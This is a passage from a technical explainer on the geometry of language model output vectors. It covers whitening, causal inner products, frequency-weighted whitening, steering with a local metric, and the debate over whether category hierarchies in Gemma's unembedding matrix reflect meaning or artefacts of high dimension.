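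| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected (small / large radius) | Median dimension (small / large radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

Only GPT-2's figures also describe an unembedding matrix, because its embedding and unembedding matrices share the same weights. The rejections affect well under 1% of tokens in each model. Failure to reject does not show that the remaining tokens lie on a manifold. A rejection could also mean that the surface is smooth but more sharply curved than the test allows.

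Robinson and colleagues suggest that some of the irregularities come from words with several meanings, citing "affect" and "monitor", each of which can be a noun or a verb. A few examples do not establish this, because many ordinary words have more than one meaning. Many of the irregular tokens in Pythia were also fragments with no clear meaning of their own.

Robinson and colleagues also argue that the dimension varies too much from token to token for the tokens to lie on a manifold. In GPT-2, the middle half of their small-radius estimates ran from 20 to 531. Quemy shows that a hub of short vectors produces most of this variation. Many estimators infer the dimension from the ratio of the distances to a token's second and first nearest neighbours. A typical ratio of 1.1 gives an estimate of about 10, and a ratio of 1.01 gives about 100. When both neighbours belong to the hub, they are almost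 equally far away, so the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate is very large. Robinson and colleagues instead count neighbours within a radius, but at small radii their method is sensitive to the same hub.

Quemy ran their released code on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, then removed the shortest 10% of the vectors and ran it again. The median small-radius dimension fell from 507 to 41, and the proportion of tokens with an estimate above 300 fell from 82% to zero. The number of tokens where the test formally rejected a manifold hardly changed, going from 3 to 2. The hub therefore caused most of the wide variation in dimension, but a few irregular tokens remained unexplained.

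The hub had also made intrinsic dimension appear to rise steeply with model size. Earlier researchers had found that the intrinsic dimension of Pythia's input embeddings rose from 27 in the 160M model to 122 in the 12B model. Quemy reproduced those values, but they fell to 10 and 17 after the same removal of tokens. Scaling every vector to length 1 gave almost the same result without removing any tokens.

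Three of the models that Quemy measured have tied weights, so their results also apply to the unembedding matrix. Removing the short vectors lowered the estimated dimension from 15 to 13 for GPT-2 and from 20 to 15 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and left it at 13 for Gemma 4. None of the three had vectors shorter than half the median length. Quemy hypothesizes that tying protects against very short vectors because every row then receives an update at every training step. Output vectors in untied models also receive such updates, so they might be less prone to becoming very short than untied input embeddings, but Quemy left those matrices for future work.

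## Whitening and other measures fitted to the model

Neighbour lists depend on the coordinates in which a model stores its output vectors, and those coordinates can change without changing any prediction. Measuring each vector against the whole vocabulary removes this dependence. The usual method is whitening, which centres the vectors and then rescales the space so that they vary equally in every direction.

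### Whitening four words

Suppose a vocabulary has four words, each with a two-dimensional vector. The first coordinate separates royal words from ordinary ones, and the second separates male words from female ones.

| Word | Raw | Centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (9, 3) | (−1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| queen | (9, −3) | (−1, −3) | (−1, −1) |
| man | (11, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| woman | (11, −3) | (1, −3) | (1, −1) |

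The mean is (10, 0). After centring, the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, and the two are uncorrelated. Whitening therefore divides the second coordinate by 3, its standard deviation, and leaves the first as it is. The cosines change a great deal:

| Pair | Raw | Centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| king and queen | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| king and man | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0 |
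| king and woman | 0.83 | −1 | −1 |

The raw cosines are high because all four vectors share a large offset. Centring removes the offset, but the gender difference is still three times as large as the rank difference, so "king" looks close to "man" and nearly opposite to "queen". Whitening gives the two differences equal weight. "King" is then equally far from "queen" and "man", and opposite only to "woman", which differs from it in both gender and rank.

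In a real matrix the coordinates are correlated, so dividing each one by its standard deviation isn't enough. The general formula uses the mean output vector μ and the covariance matrix C of the output vectors:

s(i, j) = (w_i − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (w_j − μ)

This is the dot product of two whitened vectors. Dividing it by √(s(i, i) s(j, j)) gives their cosine.

### Why the result does not depend on the coordinates

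A shift and an invertible linear map can both change cosines while leaving every probability intact. Applying both to the output vectors gives w′_i = A w_i + b. The mean becomes Aμ + b, so b cancels when the vectors are centred:

w′_i − μ′ = A(w_i − μ)

The covariance becomes C′ = A C Aᵀ, and its inverse is (Aᵀ)⁻¹ C⁻¹ A⁻¹. Putting these into the formula gives

s′(i, j) = (w_i − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ C⁻¹ A⁻¹ A (w_j − μ) = s(i, j)

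Every A cancels, so the whitened dot products and cosines stay the same. The proof needs only that C has an inverse, which it does when the output vectors vary in every direction.

Multiplying the final gain into the matrix and then centring it also removes the ambiguity in models with RMSNorm. This method uses the shape of the hidden-state space to fix the coordinates, while whitening uses the spread of the output vectors. Each method gives one set of cosines per model, but the two sets can differ.

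### From word pairs to the causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give a reason for whitening based on concepts. They define a concept as anything about the output that can change while the rest stays the same, such as its language or the gender of the person it refers to. They specify each concept with pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", and "actor" and "actress" for gender.

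If the model represents the concept as a direction, the differences between the output vectors in each pair should be parallel. Real differences are only roughly parallel, so Park, Choe and Veitch average them:

u = average of (w_queen − w_king), (w_woman − w_man), (w_actress − w_actor), …

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Gender and English-or-French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-or-French and English-or-Russian are not separable because a word cannot change its value for one and keep its value for the other. Verb tense and noun number are not separable either, because they apply to different words.

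The causal inner product uses a matrix M chosen so that the directions u and v of any two separable concepts are orthogonal, meaning uᵀMv = 0. This helps an analyst who wants to change a hidden state so that the model prefers "queen" to "king" but does not become more likely to write French. The vector added to the hidden state must have a positive dot product with the gender direction u and a zero dot product with the language direction v. Mu is such a vector, because (Mu)·v = uᵀMv = 0. M therefore converts a direction among output vectors into the matching change to the hidden state.

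Finding M from concepts would require thousands of them, so Park, Choe and Veitch estimate it from the vocabulary. They assume that a suitable M exists and that there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, with directions that span the space. They also assume that a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary has independent values on separable concepts. For example, knowing that a random token is French should barely help predict whether it refers to a man.

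Independence makes the covariance between a random token's values on two separable concepts zero:

uᵀ M C M v = 0

Let G be the matrix whose columns are the concept directions, scaled so that GᵀMG = I. The condition then becomes C = G D⁻¹ Gᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The theory leaves D free, and Park, Choe and Veitch say that they have no principle for choosing it. They set D to the identity, which makes C equal to GGᵀ, and GGᵀ is the inverse of M. The result is

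⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

This is the dot product after whitening. (Directions are differences between output vectors, so the mean has already cancelled.)

The free choice of D affects how similar two words appear. In the four-word example, the gender direction is (0, −6) and the direction from ordinary to royal is (−2, 0). These are orthogonal both before and after whitening, so the ordinary dot product and the whitened one are both causal inner products in this example. The theory therefore allows the cosine between "king" and "queen" to be −0.8, as under the ordinary dot product, or 0, as after whitening. Setting D to the identity gives 0 because it measures each concept in units of its spread across the vocabulary.

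Whether the gender and royal directions are orthogonal depends on the coordinates, unless the analyst uses C⁻¹. Suppose an equivalent model adds the second coordinate to the first, so that "king" becomes (12, 3), "queen" (6, −3), "man" (14, 3) and "woman" (8, −3). The gender direction is now (−6, −6) and the royal direction is still (−2, 0), so the ordinary cosine between them is 0.71. Their causal inner product is still zero.

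### The tests on Llama 2 and Gemma

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the method on the unembedding matrix of LLaMA-2-7B, an untied model with 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts, each with 4 to 63 word pairs. Most were grammatical, such as "accept" to "accepted" or "album" to "albums". Others linked countries to capitals, words to their translations, and common words to rarer near-synonyms.

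They first checked whether each concept had a direction. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how well the difference between the left-out pair's vectors lined up with it. Real pairs lined up much better than 100,000 random pairs for 26 of the 27 concepts. The exception was the step from a thing to its part, such as "bus" to "seats".

The causal inner product was close to zero for most pairs of concepts. The larger values were mainly between related concepts, such as the ten about verbs or the four about languages. Capitalisation also had larger values with every language pair except French and Spanish, which have similar rules for capital letters.

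The ordinary dot product did almost as well in this model. Most separable concepts were close to orthogonal under it too, which surprised Park, Choe and Veitch. Whitening still helped in some cases. The direction from common to rare words had large ordinary dot products with many unrelated concepts, and whitening made them much smaller. Under the ordinary dot product, the English-to-French direction overlapped little with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, although all three involve French. The overlap was clearer after whitening.

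The contrast was much stronger in Gemma-2B, which has tied weights. The ordinary dot products showed no sensible pattern, while the causal inner product again kept separable concepts close to orthogonal. Park, Choe and Veitch suggest that tying may make the origin of the space meaningful, but this cannot fully explain the contrast, because moving the origin does not change the difference between two output vectors. A more likely cause is that Gemma's vectors spread much more widely along some directions than others.

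In so many dimensions, a value near zero is weak evidence of separability. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a concept direction made mostly of noise would look separable from everything. The groups of related concepts are better evidence, since noise would not produce them. The same caution applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which uses the causal inner product to compare concepts across languages and interprets values near zero as approximate separability.

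Park, Choe and Veitch also tested C⁻¹u as a change to the hidden state. They added increasing amounts of C⁻¹u for gender in fifteen contexts that call for "king", such as "Long live the". The logit of "queen" rose relative to that of "king", while the gap between "King" and "king" hardly changed. After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next token; in a sentence about who usually rules a monarchy, "woman" did. This is evidence that the direction predicts behaviour, but they did not run the same test with u itself, so the result does not show how much C⁻¹ contributed.

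### Invariance is not meaning

The invariance proof shows that whitened cosines do not depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. It holds for any full-rank matrix, including one filled with random numbers, so it cannot show that these cosines measure meaning.

Whitening also forces most cosines to be small. If all the whitened vectors had the same length, the average squared cosine over the vocabulary would be exactly 1 divided by the number of dimensions, the same as for random vectors, whatever the tokens meant. Any information about meaning therefore has to be in which pairs of tokens have unusually large cosines.

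Whitening can also magnify noise, because it makes the spread equal in every direction. In one of the Coupled Adam models, it would stretch the narrowest direction about 23 times as much as the widest. If training put useful distinctions in the wide directions and left random variation in the narrow ones, nearest neighbours would be worse after whitening.

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* reports such a loss in the token embeddings of Gemma 3 models, which have tied weights. The researchers built directions from opposites such as "kind" and "cruel", and compared each word's position along them with human ratings. Whitening lowered the average correlation by about 20%. They had expected this, because people who rate something as soft also tend to rate it as kind, and whitening removes the variation that the two scales share. The example also conflicts with the independence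 assumption behind the causal inner product, because softness and kindness can vary separately, but a random word's value on one still helps predict its value on the other.

*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether the particular directions in C matter. It mapped concept directions from one language to another using the rotation that best matched the two sets, with and without whitening, in 17 models and four language pairs. As a control, it also whitened with a fake covariance matrix that had the same variances as C but in random directions. Real whitening beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons, and fake whitening beat it in 51.0%. Neither helped, and the difference between them was well within chance (p = 0.95). The test covered only transfer between languages, so whitening could still be useful for comparing tokens.

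Their other main finding fits the causal inner product better. In four models, differences between the output vectors of related words lay mostly in directions where the vocabulary varies a lot. Concept directions computed from hidden states tilted towards directions where it varies little, and in 13 of the 17 models they tilted more than random directions did. The formula C⁻¹u predicts this kind of tilt, because it divides each component of u by the vocabulary's variance in that direction.

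*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest case for whitening an unembedding matrix. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will correspond to one idea. In the paper's version, each general feature has a set of more specific features beneath it.

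Muchane and colleagues trained it on the tied matrix of Gemma 2-2B, after discarding about 70,000 rare or meaningless tokens and keeping 186,032. With whitening, the features were often readable. "Queen", for instance, activated one feature for "king" and its variants, one for words such as "lady" and "woman", and one for strings beginning with "qu". Without whitening, the researchers could find no coherent meaning in the features.

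They judged this by looking at selected examples and reported no score. The comparison also doesn't establish the cause. Their autoencoder subtracts no mean, so the shared offset could have harmed the unwhitened run, and centring alone might have fixed it. Unequal spread across directions is another possible cause. Training minimises squared reconstruction error, and in an unwhitened matrix, reproducing the few directions with the most spread reduces that error most.

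### Weighting words by frequency

Ordinary whitening gives every token the same influence on the mean and the covariance. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, argue that this misrepresents language, because "the" is more than a million times as common in English as "isotropy". They weight each word by its frequency p_i instead:

μ_p = Σ p_i w_i

C_p = Σ p_i (w_i − μ_p)(w_i − μ_p)ᵀ

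The rest of the method stays the same. The name refers to Zipf's law, which describes how a few words make up most of a text while most words are rare.

Frequency weighting changes the four-word example. Suppose "man" and "woman" each make up 40% of the text, and "king" and "queen" 10% each. The mean moves to (10.6, 0), and the standard deviations become 0.8 and 3. The whitened vectors are then:

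- king: (−2, 1)
- queen: (−2, −1)
- man: (0.5, 1)
- woman: (0.5, −1)

The cosine between "king" and "queen" rises from 0 to 0.6, because both words are royal and being royal is now unusual. The cosine between "man" and "woman" falls from 0 to −0.6. The rarer words, "king" and "queen", also have longer vectors, with a length of 2.24 compared with 1.12 for "man" and "woman".

The invariance proof holds for any fixed weights that add up to one, including these. Invariance therefore does not determine which weights to use, although the choice changed the cosine between "king" and "queen" by 0.6. Dropping rare tokens before whitening, as Muchane and colleagues did, amounts to giving them a weight of zero.

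Yokoi and colleagues tested the method on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They built a vector for each sentence from the vectors of its words. The scores measure agreement with the ratings, out of 100, for word2vec and GloVe, another program that learns one vector per word.

| Vectors | Unprocessed | Whitened with equal weights | Whitened with frequency weights |
|---|---|---|---|
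| GloVe | 46.2 | 52.2 | 66.9 |
| word2vec | 57.0 | 56.0 | 66.5 |

Frequency weights helped both sets of vectors, while equal weights helped only GloVe. One reason is that informative rare words end up with longer vectors, so they count for more in a sentence than words like "the". Comparing two single tokens by cosine would remove this advantage, because cosine ignores length.

These experiments did not use a language model's unembedding matrix. In that matrix, frequency weighting would also give tokens that never occur in training text a weight of zero, so they could not distort the mean or the covariance. These tokens would still be clustered together, as they are after centring.

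### Which logits rise and fall together

The measures so far use only the matrix, sometimes with word counts. An analyst who can run the model on text can also measure how two tokens' logits vary across contexts. If h̄ is the average hidden state over the contexts, the covariance of two tokens' logits is

Cov(h·w_i, h·w_j) = E[w_iᵀ (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ w_j] = w_iᵀ Cov(h) w_j

This is a dot product between the two output vectors, weighted by Cov(h), the covariance of the hidden states. Differences between output vectors count for little along directions where the hidden states hardly vary.

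A linear map does not change the result, because the hidden states change in the opposite way to the output vectors. A shift does change it, by adding the same varying amount to every logit. Subtracting μ from both output vectors solves this. The formula then compares each logit with the average logit in the same context:

(w_i − μ)ᵀ Cov(h) (w_j − μ)

Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation between −1 and 1.

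The result depends on the text. For example, the centred vectors for "king" and "queen" are (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Suppose that in a set of history books the hidden states have a variance of 36 along the first axis and 1 along the second, because the contexts often show a person's rank but seldom their gender. The covariance between the two logits is then 36 − 9 = 27, and the correlation is 27/45 = 0.6. With the same output vectors, the correlation is −0.8 in text where both variances are 1.

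Whitened similarity equals the logit covariance in the special case where Cov(h) is the inverse of C, so that hidden states vary most in the directions where output vectors vary least. Comparing Cov(h) with the inverse of C would show how closely a model meets this condition.

Logit covariance is directly relevant to the behaviour test if analysts estimate Cov(h) on one set of texts and check the predictions on another. Even then, a large change in a logit can be a tiny change in probability. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its logit rises by about 6.9 relative to the others, but the model still almost never writes that token.

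### A different metric for each context

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, start from probabilities instead of logits. They treat two hidden states as close if the model makes similar predictions from them, and they measure the difference by KL divergence. The calculation uses the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula:

A(h) = log Σ_y exp(h·w_y)

Its first derivative is the average output vector under the model's prediction, with each token weighted by its probability. Its second derivative is the covariance of the output vectors under the same weights, written Cov[w | h]. The KL divergence between the predictions from h and from h + δ is

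KL = A(h + δ) − A(h) − ∇A(h)·δ

For a small change δ, this is approximately ½ δᵀ Cov[w | h] δ. The covariance is therefore the local metric, which determines how much a small step in each direction matters. It varies with context because the probabilities do.

The effect can be large, as the four words show. With the hidden state (−5, 0), the model gives "king" and "queen" about 50% each. Adding (0, 0.1) to the hidden state changes this to 65% and 35%. With the hidden state (0, 5), "king" and "man" have 50% each, and the same addition changes nothing because the two words have the same second coordinate. A step along the first axis changes the probabilities at the second hidden state but not at the first. A fixed metric assigns each step the same size at both hidden states, so it cannot match the model's predictions at both.

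The earlier covariance matrices are both special cases of the local metric. The matrix C, which weights all tokens equally, is the local metric at h = 0, where every token has the same probability. The frequency-weighted matrix C_p is the local metric in a context whose predicted probabilities equal the tokens' overall frequencies. In real contexts, usually only a few tokens are plausible, so the local metric can be very different from both.

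Park, Nief and colleagues describe each prediction in two ways, by the hidden state and by the average output vector. The two descriptions give different midpoints between contexts. If one context calls for "Paris" and another for "Berlin", the midpoint of their hidden states favours words that suit both contexts, such as "the" and "called", and suppresses the two city names. The midpoint of their average output vectors gives a mixture of the two predictions, in which both cities remain likely.

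### Steering with the local metric

To steer a model towards a concept, analysts often start with a probe, a vector β whose dot product with the hidden state indicates how strongly the concept is present. The simplest method, Euclidean steering, adds a multiple of β to the hidden state. Park, Nief and colleagues object that β belongs with the output vectors, so adding it to a hidden state mixes two kinds of vector.

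Their alternative, dual steering, adds β to the average output vector and finds the hidden state that produces the result. They do this in small steps. At each one they solve

(Cov[w | h] + αI) v = β

and move the hidden state a short way along v. They then recompute the covariance, because the prediction has changed. The small constant α is necessary because the covariance often has no inverse. If the model considers only "father" and "uncle" likely, for instance, their output vectors contain no variation from male to female.

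A first step from h = 0, with α set to zero, would follow C⁻¹β. Park, Choe and Veitch used this formula for steering in every context.

Park, Nief and colleagues prove that, of all the hidden states with a given probe value, the one whose prediction is closest to the original in KL divergence lies on the dual steering path. If the probe measures the concept exactly and the concept varies independently of everything else in the prediction, this hidden state best preserves the rest of the prediction.

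They tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, which has tied weights, using contexts from a large collection of web text. The concepts were three changes of verb form and the change from English to French, with more than 300 word pairs in total. They measured the probability of the target words, whether probability moved from the word pairs to unrelated tokens, and how much the probabilities and ranking of the other tokens changed.

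Both methods could raise the concept's probability almost to 1, but dual steering disturbed the rest of the prediction less. In a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and", the model assigned high probability to verbs such as "maintain" and "operate". Dual steering moved their probability to "maintains" and "operates", while Euclidean steering moved much of it to the unrelated token "to" partway through.

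Dual steering's advantage over Euclidean steering was smaller with some probes. When β was the average difference between hidden states, Euclidean steering also kept the probability on the word pairs for several concepts, although the ranking of the other tokens could shift. The probes did not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. At the same probe value, hidden states produced by dual steering usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural contexts did.

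Park, Nief and colleagues also criticise tests based on logit differences, including the earlier test with "king" and "queen". Steering could leave the gap between "King" and "king" unchanged while raising the logit of "to" by 5, which would take most of the probability away from both. They compared dual steering only with the Euclidean method, so the experiment shows that β is a poor direction to add to a hidden state, but not how much is lost by using the fixed matrix C⁻¹ instead of a new metric at each step.

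## Concept directions and category hierarchies

Park, Choe and Veitch built their concept directions from pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Most categories have no such pairs; for example, no word is the non-animal counterpart of "dog". In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to categories like "animal", "mammal" and "bird", and concluded that, after whitening, the unembedding matrix represents a hierarchy of categories through right angles. Critics objected that meaningless categories produce the same geometry.

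### A vector for each category

Suppose adding a vector to the hidden state makes animal words more likely. If the vector represents only the concept "animal", it must not change the odds of "dog" against "cat". The change in those odds depends on the vector's dot product with the difference between the two words' output vectors, so this dot product must be zero. All animal words therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector, and all other words share a different value. Park and colleagues choose the origin so that the value for other words is zero, and the vector's length so that the value for animal words equals that length squared. Dividing the dot products by the squared length gives every animal word a score of 1 and every other word a score of 0.

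The right angles follow from the same requirement. The animal vector must not change the odds of mammals against other animals, so it has to be orthogonal to the step from "animal" to "mammal". These three vectors meet the condition:

- animal: (2, 0, 0)
- mammal: (2, 1, 0)
- bird: (2, 0, 1)

The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0), and the step from mammal to bird is (0, −1, 1). Both have a dot product of zero with the animal vector. The mammal and bird vectors have a cosine of 0.8, because each contains the whole animal vector. The theory therefore predicts that sibling categories have similar vectors, while the steps that distinguish them are orthogonal to the parent vector.

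The vectors for sibling categories should also form a simplex, a shape in which no corner lies in the flat space through the others. Three categories form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues prove this for categories to which the model can assign any combination of probabilities. If three category vectors lay on one line, moving along it to make one category more likely would always change the odds between the other two.

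### Estimating 957 categories

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. For each category they collected every word beneath it, then added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. The main tests used Gemma-2B, which has tied weights and 2,048 dimensions. The noun tests gave similar results on LLaMA-3-8B, whose weights are untied.

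They estimated each category's vector in three steps:

1. Whiten all the output vectors.
2. Average the category's whitened vectors, then multiply the average by the inverse of the covariance within the category. This favours directions along which the category's words have nearly equal values. (Most categories have fewer words than the space has dimensions, so the covariance needs a statistical correction first.)
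3. Set the length of the vector to the average projection of the category's words on that direction.

To test the vectors, they fitted each one to 70% of a category's words and scored the remaining 30%. For most categories, the held-out words scored close to 1 on average, and random words scored close to 0. As a control, they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "France". The held-out words then also scored close to 0.

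Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding the plant-to-animal direction to a hidden state. On average, the logit gap between animal and plant words would grow by 5.1, while the gap between reptile and mammal words would change by only −0.06. The changes for individual reptile–mammal pairs would vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.2. These figures come from the unembedding matrix alone, because adding the direction changes the logit gap between two words by the same amount in every context.

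The method covers only concepts that the vocabulary can express in single tokens. For example, it cannot place "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player", as Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*.

### Why nonsense categories look the same

Two posts on the forum LessWrong challenged these results in late 2024. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, by the user 7vik, applied the original code to two new collections of words. One contained six emotions, including joy and sadness, and the other contained five nonsense groups of about 100 words each, with members such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The plots showed the same right angles as the animal categories, and the nonsense groups also formed a simplex. A longer follow-up, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*,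 reported the same patterns in an untrained unembedding matrix.

The follow-up attributes the patterns to whitening and high dimension. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in magnitude, or 0.022 in Gemma-2B.

The number of dimensions also explains the clusters in the plots. Whitened vectors in Gemma-2B have an average squared length of 2,048 and a variance of 1 in every direction. The average of 100 unrelated vectors has a squared length of about 2,048/100, or 20.5, and so a length of about 4.5. Each of the 100 words has a projection of about 4.5 onto this average, because the average contains a hundredth of that word's own vector. Other words have projections around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The 100 words therefore stand well apart from the rest of the vocabulary, although they have nothing in common. Three such groups would form clusters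 at the corners of a triangle.

Held-out words can expose a nonsense category, because words left out of the average would not join the cluster. However, Park and colleagues used the full word lists for their animal plots and logit calculation. If an analyst averaged each of two unrelated groups of 100 words and used the difference between the averages as a direction, the logit gap between the groups would grow by about 6.4. This is more than the 5.1 for plants and animals, so the 5.1 is weak evidence that the direction captures meaning.

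TomasD, a reader of the first post, repeated the plots with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random groups also formed simplices, but they lay closer to the centre than the animal groups did. Averaging the vectors of related words would produce this difference, because it preserves the component they share and shrinks their unrelated parts.

Nested word lists can also create right angles between a parent and the step to its child. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* illustrates this with six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors it treats as six perpendicular axes. Suppose that a, b and c are "bleggs", and that a is a kind of blegg called a "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its members, then:

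- blegg: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)
- lant: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- step from blegg to lant: (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product of the step with the blegg vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the two are exactly perpendicular, even though both categories are invented.

### Controls that tell them apart

In a later version of the paper, Park and colleagues added two controls for the right angles. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosine between the random parent and the step from it to the child was far from zero, which they took as evidence that high dimension alone does not explain the right angles.

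That is correct, but it does not show that meaning explains the right angles. For two orthogonal vectors of equal length, the step from one to the other always has a cosine of −0.71 with the starting vector. The step from parent to child is at a right angle to the parent only if the child's vector contains the whole parent vector. Random parents don't meet this condition, but the invented bleggs do because their word lists are nested.

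In the other control, Park and colleagues shuffled the output vectors but kept the nested lists. With the full lists, the right angles remained, as the blegg example predicts. They then estimated the parent and the child from separately drawn 70% samples of their words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. For unrelated words and simple averages, the expected cosine is −0.24 if the child has half as many words as its parent, and −0.19 if it has a third as many. The cosines for the shuffled vectors did shift to around −0.2. Those for the real vectors stayed close to zero, because words in the same category resemble one another even when they fall in different samples.

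| Measurement | Shuffled vectors | Real output vectors | Separates real from random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of held-out words in their own category | Near 0 | Near 1 | Yes |
| Cosine between sibling categories | Near 0 | Positive | Yes |
| Cosine between parent and step to child, full lists | Near 0 | Near 0 | No |
| Cosine between parent and step to child, separate samples | About −0.2 | Near 0 | Yes |
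| Sibling vectors form a simplex | Expected | Expected | No |

Three of these tests therefore support a real hierarchy, but they depend on whitening to different degrees. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, the parents and steps were no longer orthogonal, even with the full lists.

Variants of the same word could still inflate the results. The word lists include forms such as "dog", "dogs" and "Dog", and a random split can put one form in the fitting sample and another in the test. A vector could then score well on held-out words partly because some are variants of words it was fitted to. Shuffling every token separately breaks up these variants as well as the categories, so it does not control for this. A stricter control would keep all forms of a word together when splitting the lists and when shuffling the vectors.

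### Joy and sadness

The posts also argued that because joy and sadness are opposites, joy words should have had negative values on the sadness axis in the emotion test, but their values clustered around zero. They concluded that a transformation that makes opposites orthogonal is a poor tool for studying models and rules out steering in both directions.

One of the paper's authors replied under the first post that the post's plot used axes for sadness and for emotions in general, without estimating a vector for joy. According to 7vik, the authors also argued by email that some contexts should make both "joy" and "sad" more likely. "She felt a mixture of" is one such context. The two concepts can therefore vary separately, and the theory does not require their vectors to point in opposite directions.

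In this theory, the sadness vector separates sadness words from the whole vocabulary, and joy words should score 0 on it, just as unrelated words like "table" should. The plot therefore cannot show whether the sadness vector is meaningful. A better test would be whether the joy and sadness vectors have a positive cosine, as vectors for two kinds of emotion should.

Steering can work in both directions even when the concept vectors are orthogonal. If joy is (1, 0) and sadness is (0, 1), subtracting sadness from joy gives (1, −1). Adding this difference to the hidden state favours joy words over sadness words, and subtracting it does the reverse. 7vik remained concerned about the consequences for steering.

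### What a simplex shows

Any three points that are not on a line form a triangle, and up to 2,049 random points in 2,048 dimensions form a simplex, so finding a simplex is almost no evidence about meaning. The author who replied to the first post said the contribution was instead to give category vectors a definite length. With that length defined, each category's words should in theory gather at a corner, but in practice they were somewhat dispersed. The abstract of the paper's first version used the term "simplices" for the shapes, while the published abstract uses "polytopes", a broader term for shapes with flat sides.

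A stronger claim is that categories form a regular simplex, with equal lengths and equal angles between all the vectors. This is the arrangement that neural collapse produces in classifiers. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, shows that one common piece of evidence for it is worthless. Take K vectors and subtract their mean, so that they add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is then zero too, and expanding it gives

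Σ_{j≠k} v_j·v_k = −Σ_k |v_k|²

If the K centred vectors have the same length, their average pairwise cosine must be −1/(K−1), whatever they represent, which is −0.11 for ten categories. An earlier version of Abrahao's work treated an average of −0.10 as a sign of a regular simplex, but random groupings of the same vectors matched or beat that score.

Abrahao's main measurements used hidden states averaged over contexts with the same next token, but the identity is algebraic and also applies to output vectors. A claim that category vectors from the unembedding matrix form a regular simplex would therefore be invalid if it rested on their average cosine after centring on their own mean. Three category vectors that have equal length after centring always form an equilateral triangle, which is a regular simplex, because they sum to zero.

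The identity does not refute Park and colleagues, who centre on the mean of the vocabulary, do not require equal angles, and do not use the average cosine as evidence. A better measure of regularity is how much the cosines between pairs vary, which centring does not fix when there are more than three vectors. Wu and Papyan (2024) use this measure in *Linguistic Collapse*.

Abrahao also gives a reason to expect an irregular shape in the unembedding matrix. Weight decay penalises the length of every row, so a long average vector adds a larger penalty for a group with many tokens than for one with few. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and two Pythia models, groups with more distinct tokens had shorter average output vectors in all 24 combinations of model, text sample and number of groups. The median correlation between length and the logarithm of group size was −0.54. A control with shuffled groups would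 help here too, because averaging more unrelated vectors also gives a shorter vector.

### A hierarchy from word statistics

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, tested the hierarchy by representing each category with the vector for its own name, such as "bird" or "fish", rather than a vector estimated from a word list. Nested lists and spelling variants split between samples therefore could not create the pattern.

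Nava and Wyart's theory starts from the observation that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. They fitted a formula in which each extra link between two words multiplies their association by about 0.29. Consider a small tree in which "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The formula gives a table of associations between these seven words. The table's largest component has the same sign for every word. The next separates plants from animals, with an eigenvalue of about 2.7. Smaller components, with eigenvalues of about 1.8, separate "flower" from "tree" and "bird" from "fish". Broad distinctions therefore account for more of the geometry than fine ones, as in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory of training.

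To test this more widely, they sampled up to 5,000 binary WordNet trees of 15 words each for every starting category. They compared the main components of Gemma-2B's whitened output vectors with those the formula predicted. The match was much closer than in a control where they shuffled the vectors among the words. Their conclusions were similar without whitening, so the broad-to-fine pattern does not depend on whitening the way Park and colleagues' right angles do.

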